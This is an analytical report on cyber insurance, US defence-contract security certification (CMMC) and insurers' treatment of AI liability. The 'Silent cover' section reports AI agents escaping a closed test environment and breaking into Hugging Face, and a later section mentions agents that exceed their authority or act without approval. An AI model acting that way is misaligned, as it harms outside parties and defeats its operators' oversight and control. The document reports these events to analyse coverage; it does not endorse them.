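Insurers had little evidence about which precautions mattered, because each kept its claims records to itself. US law allowed them to pool the data, but major insurers did not form a company to do so, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) also blame competition in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, because an insurer that demanded better security could lose the customer to one that did not. Several of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company or AVERI, so they have a stake in this reading of the history.

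*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, reports that ransomware attacks became more frequent and more costly from 2019. The US loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, rose above 50% during the pandemic. An insurer can still make a profit with a loss ratio above 50%. If it spends 30 cents of each premium dollar on staff and commissions, it keeps 20 cents at a loss ratio of 50% but loses 5 cents at 75%.

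Insurers raised prices quickly, and some companies could hardly find cover at any price. Carlo Ramadoro of the broker Lockton later recalled in Insurance Times that rates had doubled "overnight". Marsh McLennan drew up a list of 12 controls and warned that a company lacking any of them was more likely to be refused. The list included tested backups, prompt software updates and multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app. Many insurers now also want backups kept offline, where an attacker inside the network cannot reach them.

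### Questionnaires, scans and conditions

Most checks start with a form. Marsh McLennan's has hundreds of questions, many of them yes-or-no, such as whether the company requires multi-factor authentication for all remote logins. The answers are self-attested, but the company risks losing its cover if one is false.

An insurer can also scan an applicant's internet-facing systems from outside, and may require the applicant to fix any weaknesses before cover begins. The scan might find an outdated web server, but it cannot show whether the company could restore its files from a backup. Outside measurements still give some information about risk. Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that had not, and found a statistically significant correlation between incidents and measurements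 by the security-rating company Bitsight.

The policy itself may require the company to keep certain controls working all year and to save the records that prove it. This requirement addresses the lapses Verizon found between yearly card-security assessments, but an insurer may not discover a lapse until it investigates a claim.

On-site audits are rare partly because most premiums are small. Figures in Business Insurance's *Cyber insurance premiums fall in U.S. for first time, up globally* put US cyber premiums in 2024 at $9.14 billion across about 4.4 million policies, or at most $2,100 per policy. More than half of the policies were endorsements, which add cyber cover to another policy, and these brought in about $150 each. If insurers spent half of the average premium on inspection, as Hartford did with boilers, they would have about $1,000 per policy, roughly what AIB charged to audit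 the peanut plant in Georgia. Large companies pay far more than the average, so an insurer could afford to send them an engineer.

### Travelers v. International Control Services

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover in early 2022. In March, its president, Dennis Espinoza, signed the application and a separate statement about the company's use of MFA. The policy took effect on April 4, according to Insurance Journal (2022). It provided $1 million of cover. In May, ICS suffered a ransomware attack, apparently its second in two years, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022).

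According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, Travelers alleged that ICS used MFA only for its firewall, not for its server and other systems. On July 6, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which would cancel it as if it had never existed. ICS agreed seven weeks later. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the answers were false or whether anyone had meant to deceive Travelers.

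ICS itself had to bear the cost of the attack. The agreement ruled out payment to "any person or entity", so no one with a legal claim against ICS could collect from the policy either. If Travelers had asked to see the company's login settings in March, it might have found the gap before the attack.

Rescission is a cheap way to enforce a requirement, because the insurer needs to investigate only the companies that claim. But it may not deter a dishonest applicant. Consider a hypothetical company that would pay $50,000 a year for MFA and has a 3% yearly chance of an attack that would use up its $1 million policy. If it lies about having MFA and the insurer always finds out after an attack, it loses an average of $30,000 of cover a year, $20,000 less than MFA would cost. Lying would therefore leave it better off unless MFA also saved it at least $20,000 a year in other losses.

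The threat is even less effective at preventing honest mistakes, since an executive may sign the form without knowing how every server is set up. A long form also gives the insurer more chances to find a wrong answer after a breach, just as investigators could find some missing control at most breached card processors. National Law Review reports that about three-quarters of some 38,500 US cyber claims closed in 2024 ended without a payout. Insurers attribute many of these outcomes to weak controls, false statements or late notice. Not all of these claims were rejected, since a loss smaller than the deductible also ends without a payout.

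### Whether the controls reduce claims

Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to its questionnaire with a year of US claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it calculated a "signal strength":

Signal strength = P(claim | control absent) / P(claim | control present)

P(claim | control absent) is the share of companies without the control that made a claim or notified their insurer of an incident that might lead to one. If 10% of companies without a control and 5% of those with it had a claim, the signal strength would be 2. The table gives some of the results.

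| Control | Signal strength | Companies with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings on all systems | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Aim to fix high-severity software flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Test staff with fake phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Aim to fix critical software flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

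The highest figure, for enforcing secure settings, depends on the 4% of companies that did not enforce them. Among 1,000 companies, that would be only 40, so a few more or fewer claims would change the ratio greatly.

Fixing critical software flaws quickly has a lower signal strength than fixing high-severity ones quickly, even though critical flaws are more dangerous and fixing them should prevent more attacks. This is probably because the 24% of companies that aim to fix even the less dangerous flaws within a week are unusually well run in other ways. Marsh McLennan examined each control in isolation, so a control's signal strength can partly reflect other precautions that the same companies took.

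The results for MFA were weaker than insurers might have expected. The signal strength was 1.25 for MFA on all remote logins, but only 0.85 on administrator accounts and 0.84 on the most sensitive data. A signal strength of 0.85 means that companies with the control were about 18% more likely to have a claim, which Marsh McLennan treats as no discernible effect. MFA is unlikely to have caused the extra claims. Larger companies may be both more likely to use it and more attractive to attack, and some companies may have introduced it after a breach. Careful companies may also report minor incidents to their insurer that others ignore.

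Companies that used MFA in all three places had a signal strength of 1.44, which means they were about 31% less likely to have a claim than companies without these controls. An insurer that asks only "Do you use MFA?" would therefore not learn whether a company uses it in all three places, which was the issue between Travelers and ICS.

Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* describes a later study that measured how thoroughly companies used their controls. Each 25-percentage-point increase in the share of computers with software that detects attacks was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. On that estimate, a company that extended the software from half of its computers to all of them would be about 19% less likely to suffer a breach. This makes it more plausible that the software itself helps, although a company that covers every computer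 is probably more careful in other ways too.

The UK government makes a much larger claim for Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme based on five sets of technical controls against common attacks. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, an October 2024 speech, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. For the basic certificate, a company assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems.

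*Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, published on the same day, cites a lower figure from the National Cyber Security Centre. On 2022 data, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. Comparing holders of one policy is sensible because different policies cover different losses. The higher figure implies less than half as many claims from certified organisations as the lower one. If uncertified organisations made 50 claims per 1,000 policies, certified ones would make four rather than 10. The scheme might have improved, but a small number of claims could also vary this much by chance.

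In a press release, the UK government restated the result as certified organisations having made "92% fewer insurance claims" in the previous year. Read literally, this compares total claims, which doesn't show whether certified organisations were less likely to claim. Just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. If certified and uncertified organisations were equally likely to buy insurance and to claim on it, the certified group would still make over 99% fewer claims because it is so small. The minister's comparison is meaningful because it compares likelihoods rather than totals.

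Even that comparison does not separate the effect of the certificate from the effect of being the kind of company that gets one. Certified organisations told DSIT's researchers that they would very probably have introduced the controls anyway, and DSIT acknowledges that they may have been more inclined towards security from the start. DSIT also cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities studied. That was a technical test of known weaknesses, so it cannot show how many attacks a certificate prevents at companies that might have been careful without one.

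An insurer can offer certified companies a lower price even if they claim less only because they were always careful. But the requirement reduces breaches only if it makes careless companies improve. Government contracts offer a way to test this, because 35% of certified organisations in DSIT's survey said such contracts were the main reason they first sought certification. If companies that had to get the certificate also had far fewer claims than similar companies that did not have to, self-selection would be a much weaker explanation for the lower claims.

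### How much insurers can be relied on

Trout and colleagues argue that competition weakens insurers' security demands when prices are falling. They believe that if reinsurers, which insure insurers, had insisted on minimum controls, multi-factor authentication could have spread much earlier and lessened the surge in ransomware. Instead, insurers imposed these requirements only after many customers had suffered attacks.

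Reinsurance can also weaken an insurer's incentive to check. Under a quota share contract, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premiums and claims. *Cyber's next phase starts here*, a market review by the reinsurance broker Howden Re, reports an average share of 47.1% across the contracts in force on July 1, 2026. At that rate, an insurer that spent $10,000 on an audit to prevent $15,000 of expected claims would itself save only about $7,900 in claims. The audit would save the two companies money overall, but the insurer would lose money unless the reinsurer shared the cost.

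Insurance also covers only part of the damage. Trout and colleagues report that businesses with cyber insurance recover 28% of their losses from an average breach, and that insurance covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. An insurer will therefore spend less on prevention than the full damage would justify.

Requirements also go out of date as attackers adapt. National Law Review notes that insurers increasingly regard MFA codes sent by text message as inadequate. Howden Re reports that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers has fallen sharply over two years, which could make a seven-day target for fixing flaws too slow. It also says AI models appear to be helping people find more flaws, though the share that attackers exploit has fallen so far in 2026.

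Companies did change after insurers tightened their requirements, which is the best reply to these objections. Erin Halchak, head of cyber underwriting at Liberty Mutual, said in PropertyCasualty360's *The state of the cyber insurance market in 2025* (2025) that it was now "rare to see a risk that doesn't have best-in-class controls". Trout and colleagues criticize cyber insurers, but they also consider agreement on minimum controls such as MFA an improvement.

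Halchak's experience is useful but limited to companies that apply for cover. Companies that expect a refusal may no longer apply, so an underwriter can see better applicants even if security across the wider economy has not improved. Attacks also frightened companies into acting without pressure from insurers. A May 2021 attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest oil pipeline in the United States, while insurers were tightening their rules.

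Insurers could separate these causes because policies renew throughout the year, which allows the same comparison as Walmart's staggered supplier deadlines. If companies introduced MFA shortly before their own renewal dates, rather than all at once after a famous attack, the requirement probably caused the change.

### Did the requirements survive falling prices?

Prices began to fall once insurers returned to profit and competed for customers. In early 2026, US prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Howden Re estimates that prices have fallen 9.7% in the United States and 24.5% elsewhere since the start of 2024. DUAL, an underwriter in the same group, puts the fall outside the United States at 43% since late 2023, according to Araullo's *Cyber market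 approaching critical turning point in 2026, DUAL warns*. Such different estimates from two parts of the same group suggest that even price data are unreliable in this market.

The US loss ratio rose by 4.3 percentage points to 53% in 2025, passing 50% for the first time since the ransomware surge. Lower prices might explain almost half of the increase, so it doesn't by itself show that insurers had relaxed their security requirements. Howden Re's estimate implies that US prices fell by about 4% a year, and with unchanged claims, a 4% cut would raise the ratio from 48.7% to 50.7%.

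Reports conflict on whether the requirements have become stricter. *Cyber rates are falling but insurers are asking harder questions* (Rosanes, September 2026) reported that underwriters were asking for documented evidence that controls had improved, as well as questionnaires. Lockton likewise found underwriters examining controls in more detail and paying less attention to keeping existing customers. But an article published by PLUS (2025), an association of insurance professionals, warned that many insurers were "drifting away from underwriting discipline", and DUAL told Global Reinsurance that competition had led to looser terms.

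The sources may conflict partly because they mean different things by "terms". An insurer can cover more kinds of loss for less money and still insist on MFA. S&P Global quotes an underwriter at Markel who calls cyber cover "broader than ever", which would fit this explanation. Most of these sources also have something to sell. Brokers and law firms gain clients when companies worry about strict requirements, while insurers would like prices to rise. Yearly figures on how many applicants insurers refuse for lacking a particular control would be much better evidence than these impressions.

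Insurers seem to have kept the basic requirements, but those requirements have not been tested hard. Most of the cost of MFA is upfront, so a company that introduced it in 2021 has little reason to remove it when insurance gets cheaper. Insurers can therefore keep requiring it without losing many customers.

A requirement for an AI audit would be new and, for many companies, expensive. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to need minimum standards for AI agents, such as limiting an agent to the tools and data its task requires. Insurers imposed MFA when cover was scarce, but if an insurer introduced such a rule in 2026, its customers could easily find cover elsewhere. Some insurers may prefer to exclude AI losses. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers and industry bodies to press for common minimum requirements.

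## US defence contracts: from self-assessment to outside certification

For years the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, accepted companies' own word about their security, as many cyber insurers did. It then built a scheme to replace self-assessment with outside certification, but suspended the outside checks in July 2026, four months before a major expansion of them. The Department has more purchasing power than any private AI buyer, so its reasons for suspending the checks matter to anyone who hopes to demand audits through contracts.

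### Why the Pentagon wanted outside checks

Defence contractors often hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but is restricted by the government. An engineering drawing of a missile part could be CUI. A contract clause requires companies that handle CUI to follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 security requirements. They must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and impose the same duties on subcontractors (NCMBC, *CMMC Updates*, 2026).

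Companies assess themselves and enter their score in a government database. The maximum is 110, and the minimum is −203 because some unmet requirements lower the score by more than one point. When government assessors examined LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, they gave it −170, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a chronology by Secureframe, which sells compliance software.

One bad case does not show how common the problem was. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits assessment firms for the scheme, says the Pentagon turned to outside assessors in 2020 because contractors were neglecting the standard and misreporting their compliance. It gives no figures for this, and its existence depends on outside certification. The Cyber AB also had to meet the standard, and it admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment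 that followed. This admission is more persuasive because it is embarrassing. The Cyber AB adds that security staff who report a fault to their managers may seem to be admitting to poor work.

*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. Higher scores could mean better security or contractors marking themselves more generously. Government assessors could find out by checking a random sample of about 400 companies, which would be enough to estimate the share with inflated scores to within five percentage points.

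### Three levels and a suspended deadline

The scheme is called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its three levels depend on how sensitive the information is.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Check planned before the suspension | Check during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Yearly self-assessment | Unchanged |
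| 2 | CUI | 110 | Self-assessment or outside certification, depending on the contract | Self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | More sensitive CUI | Stricter than Level 2 | Government assessment | Contracts may not require Level 3 |

A company official must also affirm every year that the company still complies. At Level 2, a company may leave some requirements unmet at first, but must meet them within 180 days.

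To get outside certification, a contractor chooses and pays an accredited assessment firm, as it would for a SOC 2 report. This creates the same incentive to look for a lenient assessor. However, the firms must upload their results to a Pentagon system, so the Department could compare the firms and investigate any that pass almost every contractor.

The Department finalised the programme in October 2024 and began the first phase, based mainly on self-assessment, on November 10, 2025. The second phase would have required contractors and subcontractors that handle CUI to obtain outside certification from November 10, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. The Cyber AB told contractors in June that new contracts could include the requirement from that date, so not every company needed a certificate by then.

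On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended the second phase of CMMC and all later steps. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said the scheme was forcing innovative companies out of defence work. The Department's *About CMMC* confirms that contracts can require no more than self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, although the government still carries out some assessments itself. Contractors must still follow the security standard.

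The Department made the change by memorandum and left the underlying regulations in place, as NCMBC points out, so it could resume outside certification without writing a new rule. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force set out short- and medium-term reforms in October. The suspension was still in force in November, when President Trump made Kirsten Davies, who had ordered it, acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*.

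### How the duty reaches subcontractors

A prime contractor, which deals directly with the Pentagon, may buy parts from a machine shop that sends them to another company for heat treatment. If all three handle CUI, the flow-down clause applies the security duties to each of them. Subcontractors must also enter their own self-assessment results and yearly affirmations in the government database under the 2025 contract rule (Federal Register, 2025), so the government has a signed statement from each supplier and need not rely on the prime contractor's word.

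The rule exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. A similar clause in an AI buyer's contract could exempt the frontier developer that the buyer most wants audited, if that developer sells the same model to everyone.

Prime contractors also set requirements. In April 2026, L3Harris Missile Solutions asked suppliers that handled CUI to prove by July 30 that they had whatever certification the Pentagon's contract required. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers skip a risk survey if they have reached Level 2. It accepts either a self-assessment or an outside certificate, so suppliers gain nothing under this rule by paying for the certificate, which is stronger evidence.

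The clause can also apply too broadly. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a Georgia manufacturer, told a House subcommittee in November that her company could not remove sensitive details from an engineering drawing without making it useless to a heat-treatment firm. If that firm cannot meet the security standard, she may lose a supplier that is hard to replace. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that witnesses also complained of inconsistent labels, which lead companies to protect entire sets of documents when only a small part is sensitive. One witness said the Pentagon's task force had concluded that clearer labels were the most promising way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

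### How long certification would take

Assessment firms had issued 1,074 Level 2 certificates by late March 2026, according to Secureframe, and the Cyber AB put the total at about 2,000 in mid-August. That is an increase of about 930 in four and a half months, or roughly 2,500 a year. The US Small Business Administration says CMMC affects more than 120,000 small businesses. If all of them needed an outside certificate, certifying the remaining 118,000 would take about 47 years at that rate.

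Many of these companies may need only Level 1, for which they assess themselves. If 40,000 companies (an invented figure) needed certification, the first round would take about 15 years at 2,500 certificates a year. Because a certificate lasts three years, no more than 7,500 companies could hold a valid one at the same time. Keeping 40,000 companies certified would take about 13,300 certificates a year, and keeping 120,000 certified would take 40,000.

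However, the first 1,074 certificates had taken more than a year, so the monthly rate had nearly tripled by the summer. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the phased introduction was due to finish. To reach 13,300 certificates a year by then, the rate would have to double about once a year, which is ambitious but possible. To reach 40,000 a year, it would have to double about every seven months.

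The SBA contrasts the 120,000 businesses with roughly 100 approved assessment firms, according to SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*. Those firms can draw on more than 1,100 individual assessors, enough for about 370 teams, since each assessment requires at least three people. At 2,500 certificates a year, each team would complete fewer than seven on average, so a shortage of assessors was probably not the only limit. Many contractors had no reason to pay for a certificate until a contract required one.

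Demand for assessors would have grown quickly once contracts required outside certification. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates, Slash Waits* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors to shorten waiting times and lower fees. New assessors must pass a government background investigation that takes several months. The Cyber AB proposes to replace it with a commercial check and to allow teams of two, which would create about 550 teams from the same staff. If each team completed 20 assessments a year, annual capacity would rise from about 7,300 certificates to 11,000, still short of the 13,300 needed to cover 40,000 companies. Frontier AI has far fewer developers to examine, but also few qualified auditors.

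### What a small supplier pays

Secureframe cites SBA estimates of about $593,800 for a small company that needs outside certification and $388,600 for one that assesses itself. The second figure is so high that it probably includes the cost of the security work. If so, the suspension saves a company about $205,000, or 35%, but the company still pays most of the total. The Cyber AB likewise says that meeting the standard costs contractors more than proving that they meet it.

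Other estimates are much lower. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a company of five people, told the House subcommittee that he received a quote of just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee, for preparation, an outside assessment and any necessary fixes. Aethon Security, which sells compliance services, advertises prices from $22,500 and completion in as few as 30 days, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Aethon Security CEO on Why Contractors Can't Pause CMMC*. A company with complicated systems may pay more than this starting price.

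Contractors can charge some of these costs back to the government, but a new supplier needs the certificate before it can win a contract that would cover them. A Senate bill would offer grants of up to $100,000 towards assessments from a total budget of $50 million, enough for 500 grants of the maximum size.

Certified companies may also have to pay again before the three years are over. The Cyber AB says a significant change to a certified network requires a complete new assessment, which discourages companies from improving their security. It wants assessors to be able to examine only what has changed. A similar rule for AI would be even more expensive if every new model version required a full audit, and it could lead a developer to postpone a safety fix.

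### The price of a false statement

The False Claims Act allows the US government to recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. A contractor that knowingly and falsely says it meets the security standard, then bills the government, risks having to pay much more than it would have lost by answering honestly. Private citizens can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, so employees who know about a false score have a reason to report it.

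LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had failed to meet security requirements on two Navy contracts between 2021 and 2025. In November, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which make defence and aerospace equipment, agreed to pay $13 million. The Justice Department alleged that they lacked required security plans, stored protected information with an unsuitable cloud provider and submitted inaccurate assessments. Both cases were settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

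Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) points out that the government did not allege a data breach in the ILC case. The False Claims Act can punish a false answer before any attack, whereas a cyber insurer often discovers one only after an attack. This makes a signed statement to the government more credible than an ordinary marketing claim. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* argues that the suspension may increase contractors' legal risk, because the Pentagon now depends more on their self-assessments.

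The threat may still be too weak to deter small companies. Suppose a company could save $388,600 by ignoring the standard and would pay $507,144, as LOGZONE did, if the government found out. Complying would be cheaper only if the company expected at least a 77% chance of discovery. Legal fees and lost contracts would lower that figure, but few companies are likely to think discovery that probable. The law also does little about the sincere overconfidence that the Cyber AB found in its own self-assessments.

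Occasional government assessments strengthen the threat of a False Claims Act case. The Justice Department named no whistleblower in the LOGZONE case, and the government assessors who scored the company at −170 took part in the investigation. A private AI buyer cannot use the Act over its own purchases, but it could write a specific safety statement into the contract, require compensation if the statement is false and reserve the right to send an auditor.

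### Are small suppliers leaving?

The Department said that data, including SBA reports, confirmed that CMMC was driving companies out. But when it announced the suspension, outside certification was not yet a general condition of defence contracts, so companies that had already left were mostly reacting to the existing security standard, their customers' demands or the expected cost of certification. While it lasts, the suspension removes the cost of certification but leaves the other two pressures in place.

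The Department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Companies facing high costs had the most reason to reply. In a survey by Redspin, most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so it benefits from that result, and its survey did not cover companies that had left the market.

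The Cyber AB argues that small companies can cope with the standard because about 80% of the assessment firms are small and most have met it themselves. But unlike a machine shop, these firms specialise in security and expected to earn money from the scheme.

Contract records would provide better evidence. Researchers could compare the share of small suppliers handling CUI that stop bidding with the share among similar suppliers that need only Level 1. If both groups shrank at the same rate, the requirements for CUI would probably not be the cause. Comparing breaches in the same way would show whether certification improves security.

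The Pentagon could also reduce the number of companies that need a full assessment. Witnesses at the November hearing proposed secure online workspaces, where small suppliers could use sensitive documents without building their own protected systems. One assessed workspace could then serve many companies. Giddens supported the idea but noted that machinists would still need some printed drawings on the shop floor.

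## Liability insurers and AI: exclusions, new policies and correlated losses

The Pentagon had enough purchasing power to demand outside certification but backed away because of the cost to suppliers. Most liability insurers, which pay when a policyholder owes money to people it has harmed, do not yet demand checks on AI. Much of their policy wording predates generative AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI, while a smaller group of insurers sells policies that explicitly cover AI.

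### Silent cover

Cover is "silent" when a policy neither names nor excludes AI. If an AI hiring tool discriminates against applicants, the employer's policy for employment disputes may pay because it covers discrimination without specifying the cause. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) gives similar examples in which general liability insurance may cover self-driving car accidents, and cyber or property insurance may cover the failure of a logistics system that halts deliveries.

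Most insurers still had not specified how their policies treat AI in September 2026, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). This can lead to disputes over coverage. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues. As National Law Review points out, this kind of fraud could count as a crime, a cyber incident or a failure of internal controls. Several policies might therefore seem relevant without any of them paying.

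In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, explains that a victim's cyber policy may well cover such an attack, since typical wording applies to any unauthorised access, whoever or whatever is responsible. The company that runs the agent is less well protected, because its own cyber policy does not automatically cover harm to others, and its errors-and-omissions (E&O) policy, which covers professional mistakes, generally requires a wrongful act by the company. The victim's insurer may therefore have to pay, although it has no contract with the developer through which to demand an audit.

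Under silent cover, the policyholder's own insurer also has little reason to ask about AI. An insurer that has not decided whether it covers a risk has not priced it, so it cannot offer a discount for an audit.

### The three exclusion forms

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO, unrelated to the international standards body) writes the standard wording that most US commercial insurers use. In January 2026, it introduced three optional endorsements, which are additions that change what a policy covers. The table follows Verisk's descriptions, as given in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

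| Form | Insurance it changes | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI-generated search summary falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing it. Either of the first two forms could remove a business's general liability cover for such a claim. CG 40 48 would leave the cover in place if the business's chatbot instead gave instructions that led a customer to flood a kitchen.

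The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which can cover much more than harm "caused by" it. Suppose a builder asks a chatbot to draft a safety checklist, a supervisor edits it, and a visitor is later hurt by a hazard missing from the list. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the chatbot's draft, even though the supervisor also missed the hazard. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises policyholders to negotiate for wording that requires more than an incidental link between the AI and the harm.

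Some insurers want to exclude more than these forms allow. By late 2025, the large insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from the ordinary liability cover they sell to companies. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The coverage gap*, and presented the request as a way to keep its options open.

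Berkley has also introduced an "absolute" exclusion for E&O policies and for directors' and officers' liability insurance, which covers claims against a company's leaders. The exclusion, as Jones Day quotes it, defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, which would include an email spam filter. A policyholder could hardly run an office without using something the exclusion covers, so choosing a safer AI supplier would not restore its coverage.

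It is much less clear how many policies contain an exclusion. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. An insurer that filed all three standard forms in all 49 states would account for 147 filings, so about 16 such insurers could account for the total. A filing also allows an insurer to use the wording but does not require it to. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the same 2,369 records as "in force", whereas Bloomberg Law calls the rollout of AI exclusions limited. They can both be right if insurers have forms approved for use but rarely attach them to policies.

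Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler in July that nobody might know how widely insurers used the forms until policies came up for renewal. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies. They were not yet widespread in cyber policies in December, according to Stewarts. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, had warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers and policyholders' lawyers attract clients when cover looks doubtful, so a count of renewed policies that contain the forms would be better evidence than their warnings.

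### Policies that cover AI

HSB, which began by inspecting boilers in Hartford and now belongs to the reinsurer Munich Re, launched an AI liability policy for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026. It covers the kinds of harm that CG 40 47 excludes, such as injuries caused by an AI-controlled heating system or a copyright claim over an AI-written brochure. From January 1, 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy addresses agents that exceed their authority, act without required approval or expose data. It also covers some of the policyholder's own losses, including runaway charges for AI use.

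Larger companies can buy more cover, but it is still limited. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is less than half of what Wolf River is seeking from Google.

These policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law found that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. If a supplier replaces the version of a model that a company declared, the company may need to check whether it is still covered. The black-box exclusion is a bigger problem, because even developers cannot fully explain why a frontier model gives a particular answer.

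Insurers often base these policies on simulations that estimate an AI system's error rate. In a hypothetical example, an underwriter sends a customer-service chatbot 10,000 test questions and finds 50 harmful errors, a rate of 0.5%. If the chatbot answers 200,000 questions a year, it should make about 1,000 such errors. If one in a hundred leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $2,000, the insurer can expect to pay $20,000 a year.

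Hindustan Times calls this testing a "de facto audit". The party doing it loses money if the estimate is too low, so the testing is better evidence than a questionnaire. But it measures one product's frequent mistakes, and would not reveal whether the developer of the underlying model had hidden a bad test result or left the model's weights poorly protected. An auditor could look for both at the higher AI Assurance Levels.

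QBE, another insurer, asks about a company's practices as well as its product. It covers fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only if the policyholder shows that it complies with the Act's governance rules. AI Central does not specify who must verify compliance, so QBE could require an outside audit or accept the company's own documents. The AI Underwriting Company, which combines insurance with a standard and an audit, comes closest to the arrangement AVERI wants. It is unclear whether any other insurer requires an independent audit for AI cover.

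The size of the policies helps explain why audits are not routine. At a hypothetical premium of 2% of the limit, Munich Re's largest policy would bring in $1 million, about the cost of one AAL-2 audit. A policy for a small business would bring in far less. An insurer could pay for a thorough audit of a model only by spreading the cost over many customers who use that model.

### When one model causes every loss

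Customers that use the same AI model expose their insurer to correlated losses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The expected total loss is $10 million a year, whether the losses happen separately or together.

If the losses are independent, the number of claims will usually be close to ten, and the chance of more than 20 is about 0.15%. The standard deviation of total losses is about $3.1 million. If one shared model causes all the losses, the insurer pays $1 billion in one year out of 100 on average and nothing in the other years, and the standard deviation rises to $99.5 million.

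Real losses would probably fall between these extremes. If the correlation between any two customers' losses is ρ, which is 0 for independent losses and 1 for losses that always occur together, the standard deviation of the total is:

SD = L · √(n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ])

Here n is the number of customers, p is each customer's chance of a loss, and L is the size of the loss. The table compares the standard deviation with the expected loss as n grows.

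| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation, 1,000 customers | As a share of expected loss | Same share with 100,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.1 million | 31% | 3% |
| 0.01 | $10.4 million | 104% | 100% |
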